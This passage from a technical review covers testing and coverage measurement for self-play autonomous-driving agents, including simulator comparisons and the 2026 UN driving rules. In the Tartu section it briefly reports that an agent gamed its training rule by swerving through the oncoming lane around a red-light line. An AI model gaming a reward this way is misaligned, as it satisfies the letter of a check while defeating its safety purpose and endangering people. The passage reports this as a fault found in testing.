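- how long the car was less than three seconds from a collision
- how many road users were within 40 m
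- how far away the goal was

They halved the result if the route required no turn or lane change, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes. Like Althoff and Lutz's method, this finds scenes that should be hard for any driver, without using the failures of a particular agent.

### Right of way in Tartu

A test oracle that checks only for collisions will also miss a car that fails to give way if the other car avoids it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) looked for such failures in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a self-play agent on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. They then constructed scenes to test individual traffic rules and judged the results by eye.

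In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The policy drove both cars and caused no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene, so there is no evidence that the policy used the line.

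Sisask and colleagues did not penalise cars for crossing stop lines, partly because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Two copies of the same policy can avoid crashing by following a convention of their own, but a human driver on the main road wouldn't know it.

The agent was also unreliable at crosswalks. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove across in front of them in 15% of the scenes. It did much better when it started in the wrong lane for a turn, turning from that lane in only one of 128 scenes.

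Other faults appeared on CARLA's standard routes. In training, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent lost points for touching it. The agent learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training rule, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

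The agent also relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. It sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was approaching. Both would brake and then stay stuck because neither would make room. Sisask and colleagues saw a related problem in Waymax, a simulator that uses the Waymo recordings. In 11% of the 56 failures they inspected there, the agent moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In training, the other car would have been driven by the same policy and might have made way.

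In another 20% of the Waymax failures, a vehicle appeared directly in front of the agent's car or inside it. A recorded start can therefore be as unfair as an invented one, so testers still need to check whether the failures are valid. When Waymax replays the human drives, it counts 0.32% of them as leaving the road, so some off-road failures may come from errors in the map or the oracle.

### Recorded cars that don't react

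A test that starts from a recorded scene must specify how the other vehicles move after the start. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) has the policy drive all 32 vehicles in its main test. In a second test, the policy drives one car and the others replay their recorded paths.

Replay can cause crashes that would not happen on a real road. Suppose a recorded driver travels at 15 m/s and another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. If the agent drives the first car at 12 m/s, the replayed follower gets 3 m closer every second and hits it after 6.7 seconds. A real driver would have slowed down. Under Dynasto's rules, this would count as a valid failure because the follower never accelerated.

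In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) tested a self-play agent in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and replays the other traffic. Cars hit the agent from behind in 147 of 441 test scenes. AlpaSim doesn't count these crashes as failures, but they cut the drive short and lower the agent's progress score.

Yin and colleagues then trained the agent further, mostly as a single car among replayed traffic. This took less than 1% as many steps as the original self-play. The number of scenes with a rear-end crash fell to 13, and the average score rose from 61.1 to 89.3 out of 100. About two-thirds of that gain came from the scenes where cars had hit the agent from behind. None of the 441 scenes were in the training set.

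Yin and colleagues call the rear-end crashes an artefact of replay. Much of the gain therefore reflects the agent learning to keep up with cars that never brake for it. Some of the gain may be a real improvement, because the test included highway drives faster than anything in the agent's self-play. On HUGSIM, another simulator, the extra training lowered the score from 75.7 to 71.2.

Testing an agent among copies of itself has the opposite problem, because the traffic behaves exactly as the agent expects. Distelzweig and colleagues kept the recorded starts and changed only the other vehicles' behaviour. A scene scores zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The table shows their self-play agent's average scores out of 100.

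| Other vehicles | Random scenes | Hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of self-play agent | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| Model trained on human driving | 56.8 | 47.2 |
| Cautious self-play agents | 52.3 | 40.1 |
| Replayed recordings | 53.4 | 37.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play agents overfit to the traffic they train with. Part of the drop under replay may be the artefact that Yin and colleagues found. Any collision ends the rollout, so an agent hit from behind before reaching its goal scores zero even if it was not at fault. But the score also drops with all three other kinds of traffic, which react to the agent, so replay can't fully explain the drop.

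### Choosing harder scenes for training

Indago starts its searches from an agent's past failures, and the same idea can guide training. Ordinary self-play picks recorded scenes at random and soon spends most of its time on scenes the agent can already handle. A *curriculum* instead picks the scenes from which the agent still has the most to learn.

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, added a curriculum called CL4AD to GPUDrive. It gives each scene a score and replays high-scoring scenes more often. They tried seven scores, one of which is

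*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* here is the share of vehicles in the scene that reach their goals. The score is 0.25 when half of them succeed, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when none do. This directs training towards scenes that the agent can partly handle and away from those where every vehicle fails.

The curriculum then ranks the scenes and gives the scene at rank *r* a weight of *r*^(−1/β). The top scene has ten times the weight of the hundredth when β = 2, but only about three times when β = 4, so training covers more scenes at the higher value. Scenes that have not come up for a while get extra weight because their scores may be out of date.

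With 1,000 training scenes, the curriculum reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random selection, cutting training time by 77%. With 80,000, the best score reduced the number of steps by 72%, but simply favouring crowded scenes worked just as well.

However, the test on unseen scenes was easy because Waymo withholds most of each recording in its public test set. The goals were therefore only about one second's drive away, and the cars had little time to crash. This problem should not affect Cornelisse and colleagues' results, because their unseen scenes came from the validation set.

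Another measurement raises doubts about how safely the curriculum agents drove. Koprulu and colleagues compared the final agents with recorded human driving. On the measure of staying on the road, the agent trained on randomly selected scenes scored 0.90 and the curriculum agents scored between 0.69 and 0.80. Koprulu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in realism, but the recorded drivers hardly ever left the road, so the lower scores probably mean that the curriculum agents left it more often.

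### Going back to before the failure

The decision that causes a failure may come several seconds before it. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, therefore restart failed training scenes from partway through. They began with a self-play agent that had already trained for 100 billion steps and gave it another billion. Its network takes a driving style as an input, so the same policy can drive cautiously or aggressively. Their method works as follows:

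1. When a vehicle fails, look back at the agent's own estimates of how well the drive was going.
2. Return to the last saved moment when the estimate was at least halfway between its recent high and its value at the failure. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, this is the last saved moment when it was 0.5 or higher.
3. Retry from there with five driving styles, while the other cars react as usual.
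4. Keep a retry only if the vehicle reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that didn't before, or does so earlier.
5. Repeat the best retry with new random numbers to check that it wasn't luck.
6. Train the agent to drive that way in its normal style.

About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the repeat test.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on the two sets of scenes from Distelzweig and colleagues, neither of which Wei's group had used for training. Each figure below is an average over eight kinds of traffic. The middle column shows the effect of using the extra billion steps for ordinary self-play.

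| Measure | Original agent | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, random scenes | 66.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Score, hardest scenes | 58.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| Timeouts repaired, hardest scenes | – | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| At-fault collisions, hardest scenes | 3.75% | 2.17% | 2.57% |

CounterPlay therefore reduced failures on unseen scenes, mostly because the agent was less likely to wait until time ran out. In the hardest scenes, 23% of the original agent's runs ended in timeouts, and CounterPlay succeeded in nearly half of those. It also failed in about 5% of the cases that the original agent had completed.

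Ordinary self-play did slightly better on at-fault collisions. Some of the crashes it avoided probably became timeouts, since the collision rate fell by 42% but only 30% of the original crash cases became successes. The agent trained with CounterPlay completed more drives and still crashed less than the original agent.

Wei and colleagues also tried an adapted version of CL4AD on their experienced agent. It scored 58.8 on the hardest scenes, almost the same as ordinary self-play. A curriculum may therefore help an agent learn faster without preventing many of the failures that remain after long training.

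### A search that is still missing

None of these methods creates new initial configurations to test the agent. CL4AD chooses among recorded scenes, and CounterPlay returns to moments that arose in training. For future work, Koprulu and colleagues suggest mutating the scenes, for example by shifting vehicles, changing their speeds, adding or removing them, or moving their goals. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a guided search over initial configurations against a self-play driving agent.

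Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports 390,000 simulation steps per second on one graphics card. If each vehicle's step counts separately, a nine-second rollout with 32 vehicles takes about 2,900 steps. Simulating four million variations on one recorded scene, as many as in the Lunar Lander map, would then take about eight hours, plus the time to run the policy.

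## How much of the space of initial configurations a search covers

Four million variations on one recorded scene would be a large test. Whether they would cover the scene depends on how many numbers vary and on what the tester means by coverage. Researchers use the word for at least four quantities:

- *Input coverage* is the share of all permitted initial configurations that the tests have reached.
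- *Traffic coverage* is the share of expected traffic that the tests represent, so a common configuration counts for more than a rare one.
- *Failure-region coverage* is the share of the failure region that the tests have found.
- *Failure-mode coverage* is the share of the agent's different kinds of failure that the tests have found.

### The same agent under three searches

Suppose a tester varies only the agent's speed and the gap to the car ahead, and divides each range into ten bands. This makes 100 cells, and suppose the agent behaves the same way throughout each one. Thirty of the cells account for 90% of real traffic, and the agent is safe in all of them. It fails in ten of the others. It brakes too late in a block of eight cells, and it swerves off the road in two adjacent cells far from that block.

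| Search | Cells tested | Input | Traffic | Failure region | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common traffic only | 30 | 30% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Guided search that stays near its first crash | 12 | 12% | about 2% | 80% | 50% |
| Every second cell, as on a chessboard | 50 | 50% | about 50% | 50% | 100% |

A tester who used only common traffic would report 90% coverage and no failures. The guided search finds most of the failure region but produces no run in which the agent swerves. MDPFuzz had a similar weakness in CARLA, where the many failures it found fell into only two groups of behaviour.

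A tester can calculate input and traffic coverage without knowing where the agent fails. The other two quantities are shares of an unknown total, so researchers usually replace that total with the failures that at least one of the compared methods found. For example, Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing covered 86% of the configuration clusters, but a kind of failure that every method missed would not lower that figure.

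### Why nobody can test every start

If a scene has 11 parameters and the tester tries ten values of each, there are 10¹¹ combinations. At one second per rollout, running them all would take about 3,200 years. The self-play simulator in the previous section runs roughly 130 rollouts per second and would take about 24 years. A twelfth parameter would multiply either time by ten.

The same calculation gives the number of values per parameter that a tester can try with a given number of rollouts. With 10,000 rollouts, that number is only 2.3. With four million, the number used to map the two-parameter Lunar Lander task, it would be just under four.

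Random testing can still find failures that depend on only a few of the parameters. If the agent fails whenever two parameters each lie in a particular tenth of their range, the failure region fills 1% of the space, however many other parameters there are. By the 3/*p* rule, about 300 uniformly random rollouts give a 95% chance of finding it. A failure that needs three such conditions takes about 3,000 rollouts, and one that needs five takes about 300,000. Guided searches are therefore most useful for failures that need several unusual conditions at once.

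Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on exhaustive testing for this reason and trained a search method to make Baidu's Apollo fail. Apollo is a driving system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. When the search could change the weather, it learned to set dense fog, and Apollo stopped because it could no longer read the traffic lights. When the search could change only another vehicle's speed, it made that vehicle reverse while Apollo was behind it, and the two collided. Few testers would count this collision as a valid failure. Despite its title, the paper does not measure coverage, because it reports two individual failures without estimating how many others exist.

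### Growing a tree over starting positions

A search can instead aim for coverage directly. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this while training a learned agent in HighwayEnv, with a *rapidly exploring random tree* over the vehicles' starting positions. The tree grows as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the space of starting positions.
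2. Find the nearest start already in the tree.
3. Add a new start a fixed distance from it, in the direction of the random point.
4. Run a training episode from the new start.

The tree tends to grow into unexplored parts of the space. Suppose the only parameter is a gap between 0 and 100 m, and the tree contains gaps of 10, 12 and 14 m. A random point has an 86% chance of landing above 14 m, and if it does, the tree adds a longer gap.

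The probability that an episode starts from a new point in the tree begins at 100% and is multiplied by 0.998 after each episode, so it is about 13% after 1,000 episodes. When an episode doesn't start from a new point, Kusari takes the start that has earned the highest reward so far and changes it slightly.

To measure coverage, Kusari collects the states that the agent passes through over a batch of episodes. A method called t-SNE places them on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together. Kusari then lays a grid over the map and calculates

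coverage = occupied cells / all cells.

Kusari calls this "approximate pseudo-coverage", because a higher value is better but 100% wouldn't mean that the agent had seen everything.

The clearest results come from Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Across 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, the tree raised coverage by 19.5% and reward by 42.3%. For the highway task, Kusari plotted one run with the tree and one without. Coverage and reward were higher with the tree, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell how reliable the difference is.

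The measure is also of limited use to a tester. It counts states from training, when the agent's weights are still changing, so it doesn't show how the finished agent behaves in them. The map covers only states the agent has visited, so regions it never reached don't appear as empty cells. Because t-SNE draws a new map for each batch, the same cell can represent different states in different batches. The higher reward could partly come from easier starts, because many later episodes begin close to the most successful one.

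The tree could still be useful for testing a fixed agent if the tester varied the starts with the lowest reward instead of the highest. The number of dimensions would remain a problem. Five vehicles have ten position coordinates, so a grid with only two values per coordinate has 1,024 points, about as many as a tree of 1,000 starts.

### Checking a search against a known failure region

Kusari's map doesn't record failures. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (2024), Sorokin, Safin and Nejati first mapped the failures, then measured how well several searches covered them.

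The tested system is an industrial valet-parking system that drives a car to a free space. It combines a lidar-based obstacle detector, a path planner and a path follower, so it is not a single learned policy. In the test scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The tester varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. The system fails if the car gets too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast.

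Sorokin and colleagues tried every combination of 25 values for each of three parameters, which took 15,625 simulations and about 43 hours. The system failed in 558 of them under the loosest of three definitions of failure, and these 558 formed the *reference set*. With a fourth parameter, the same procedure would have taken about 45 days, and with a fifth about three years.

To score a search, they measured the straight-line distance from each failure in the reference set to the nearest failure that the search had found. The average is the *Coverage Inverted Distance*:

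CID = (1/|*Z*|) Σ min ‖*z* − *a*‖.

The sum is over every failure *z* in the reference set *Z*, and the minimum is over the failures *a* that the search found. A lower value means better coverage. In an illustration with two separate failure regions, a few points in each region scored 0.163. More points packed into only one region scored worse, at 0.237, because they were all far from the reference failures in the other region. Points spread well through both regions scored 0.084.

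Sorokin and colleagues ran each search ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run. The genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, had two objectives, to bring the car close to the pedestrian and to keep its speed high at that moment. A second version also rewarded candidates that were far from earlier finds and replaced some weak candidates with random ones. The swarm search moved a group of candidates towards the best results found so far.

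| Search | CID, loose definition | CID, medium | CID, strict | Failures in one run, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 | 89 |
| Swarm search | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 | 57 |
| Genetic algorithm with diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 | 137 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 | 429 |

The genetic algorithm found almost five times as many failures as random testing but covered the failure region much worse, because its failures were clustered. Random testing had the lowest average distance under all three definitions, although the difference from both genetic algorithms was not statistically significant under the strict one. Random testing also did best on a second system, a neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

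Sorokin and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A search with two objectives moves towards the Pareto front, which is normally a curve and so can't fill an area. Once the search has found a fast, close encounter, it favours that over milder failures, even though the oracle counts those as failures too. This argument describes where the search ends up, but Sorokin and colleagues also scored the failures recorded along the way, so the measured distances are stronger evidence than the geometry.

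Random testing could do this well only because the system failed fairly often. Even under the strict definition, 0.4% of the grid failed, so 2,000 random tests should find about eight failures. If an agent fails once in 100,000 rollouts, 2,000 random tests have a 98% chance of finding no failures. A guided search that finds one small part of the failure region would then be better.

A search can also score well on average distance while missing a small failure mode. Suppose a search leaves every reference failure at a distance of 0.07, except for five that form a separate region at a distance of 1. Its score would be 0.078, better than any guided search in the table, even though it missed that region completely. The grid may also miss failures, because the pedestrian's starting times were about 0.2 seconds apart and a failure that needs more precise timing could fall between them.

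Nabhan and colleagues had earlier measured the percentage of failing grid points that lie within a fixed distance of a discovered failure. This measure is easier to interpret, but it depends on the distance the tester chooses.

### From one simulator to another

Even a complete map of the failure region would describe failures in only one simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one and compared the outcomes. They tested Autoware Mini, which combines separate modules for detection, planning and control, and FrenetiX, a planner that samples possible paths. Neither is an end-to-end learned agent, so the study is better evidence about simulators than about the weaknesses of learned driving.

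For Autoware Mini, the fast simulator supplies the exact positions of obstacles and uses a simple model of the car's motion. The detailed simulator, CARLA, simulates the lidar and the vehicle's physics. FrenetiX ran in a similar pair of simulators.

The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. The paper reports the higher rate for Autoware Mini, but its precision and recall figures imply that the rates are swapped. In most of the scenarios where the simulators agreed, both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Based on the precision and recall figures, the fast simulator reproduced 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 25% for FrenetiX. A tester who had covered the fast simulator's whole failure region could therefore have missed most of the failures in the detailed one.

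SimFusion is designed to get the benefits of both. A genetic algorithm chooses the scenarios, and a classifier trained on scenarios that ran in both simulators predicts whether the two simulators will agree on each new one. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise it runs in the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures per run that the detailed simulator confirmed and, in brackets, the share of failure groups covered.

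| Search | Pedestrian, Autoware Mini | Cut-in, Autoware Mini | Lane change, FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

The 100% for the cut-in means that SimFusion found every group that any of the compared searches found, but there may be groups that none of them found. SimFusion also missed failures because it relied on the fast simulator too often. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed.

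Much of the gain seems to come from using both simulators. Choosing between them at random found only about a fifth fewer failures than choosing with the classifier, and still found many more than using the detailed simulator alone.

Exhaustive testing would be even less practical with only the detailed simulator. The FrenetiX scenario has 11 parameters, and the search that used only this simulator took an average of 320 seconds per test. At that rate, testing a grid with ten values for each parameter would take about a million years.

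### Starts and searches that give different results when repeated

Chance can change the outcome even within one simulator. In the braking example with a random delay, the agent crashes 30% of the time from a gap of 80 m, so a tester needs nine rollouts from that gap for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. With 1,000 rollouts, the tester can try 1,000 configurations once each or about 110 configurations nine times each. Repeating rollouts gives more certainty about each configuration but lowers input coverage.

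How often real outcomes change between runs depends on the simulator. Xu and colleagues' reruns don't isolate this effect, because the agent had changed too. Sorokin and colleagues reran scenarios in the detailed simulators when the outcomes were inconsistent. They report no substantial flakiness in preliminary experiments, but give no rate.

Results also vary between runs of the same search. In the pedestrian scene, six three-hour searches that used only the detailed simulator found 32, 47, 69, 74, 85 and 150 failures. In the valet-parking study, the standard deviation of the genetic algorithm's coverage distance under the loose definition was 0.055, compared with 0.004 for random testing. A single run of a guided search is therefore weak evidence of how much the method usually covers.

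Repeated searches can help estimate how many failure modes remain undiscovered. If two independent searches find eight and six modes, with four in common, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the searches found ten different modes, so about two would remain. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same difficult modes, which is likely when they use the same score.

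### What a search that finds nothing establishes

*Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating software tests, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. If the simulator is deterministic, a search that finds no failures proves that the agent passes from the configurations tested, in that simulator and according to that oracle, but any broader conclusion needs a further assumption.

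The 3/*n* bound from random testing depends on *P* matching the traffic the agent will meet. A guided search gives no such bound, so a tester who wants both a guided search and a bound can reserve part of the budget for random draws and calculate the bound from those alone. Low variance among the results is not a substitute for the bound, as the racing bends example showed.

Another possibility is to assume that the agent's safety margin changes gradually. In the original braking example, the agent stops with 5 m to spare from a gap of 80 m. If shortening the gap by a metre can never reduce the margin by more than a metre, this one rollout rules out a crash from any gap between 75 and 80 m. Enough passing tests could prove that the agent avoids a crash across the whole range. But a learned policy doesn't come with such a limit, because a small change in its input can lead to a different action.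 The number of tests would also grow with every added parameter, as it does for a grid.

A tester can also measure how often the search finds known failures, for instance in a weaker version of the agent. This detection rate determines how reassuring an unsuccessful search is. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a certain failure mode. If the search finds such modes 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to 17%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance drops only to 44%. The detection rate may be lower for the finished agent than for the weaker one, because training may have removed the failures that were easiest to find.

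### What regulators ask for

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules' two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

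The proposed technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and report on its performance after launch.

How much testing is enough was still under discussion in the months before adoption. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would judge coverage by operating environment, driving skills, type of scenario and compliance with road rules. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that no single item can robustly document coverage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). In another proposal, on testing what the vehicle does when it can't continue normally (the fallback response), the Commission encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose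 and how many. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

These criteria mostly concern input and traffic coverage. They don't include the share of the failure region that the tests have found, understandably, since nobody can calculate it for a real vehicle. But a manufacturer could include every listed type of scenario and still choose easy initial configurations within each one. A proposal from the engineering organisation SAE addresses part of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an assessor could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, ask for more tests and vary the scenarios already tested. A guided search would be a natural way to choose those variations.

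Foretellix interprets the new regulation more strictly in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The company says that manufacturers must prove scenario coverage with a documented method, metrics and targets, and that miles driven don't count as evidence. It sells tools for testing automated vehicles, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation.

The rules are likely to change. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. In October 2026 the UN working group was already planning a second phase of work that would run until 2028.
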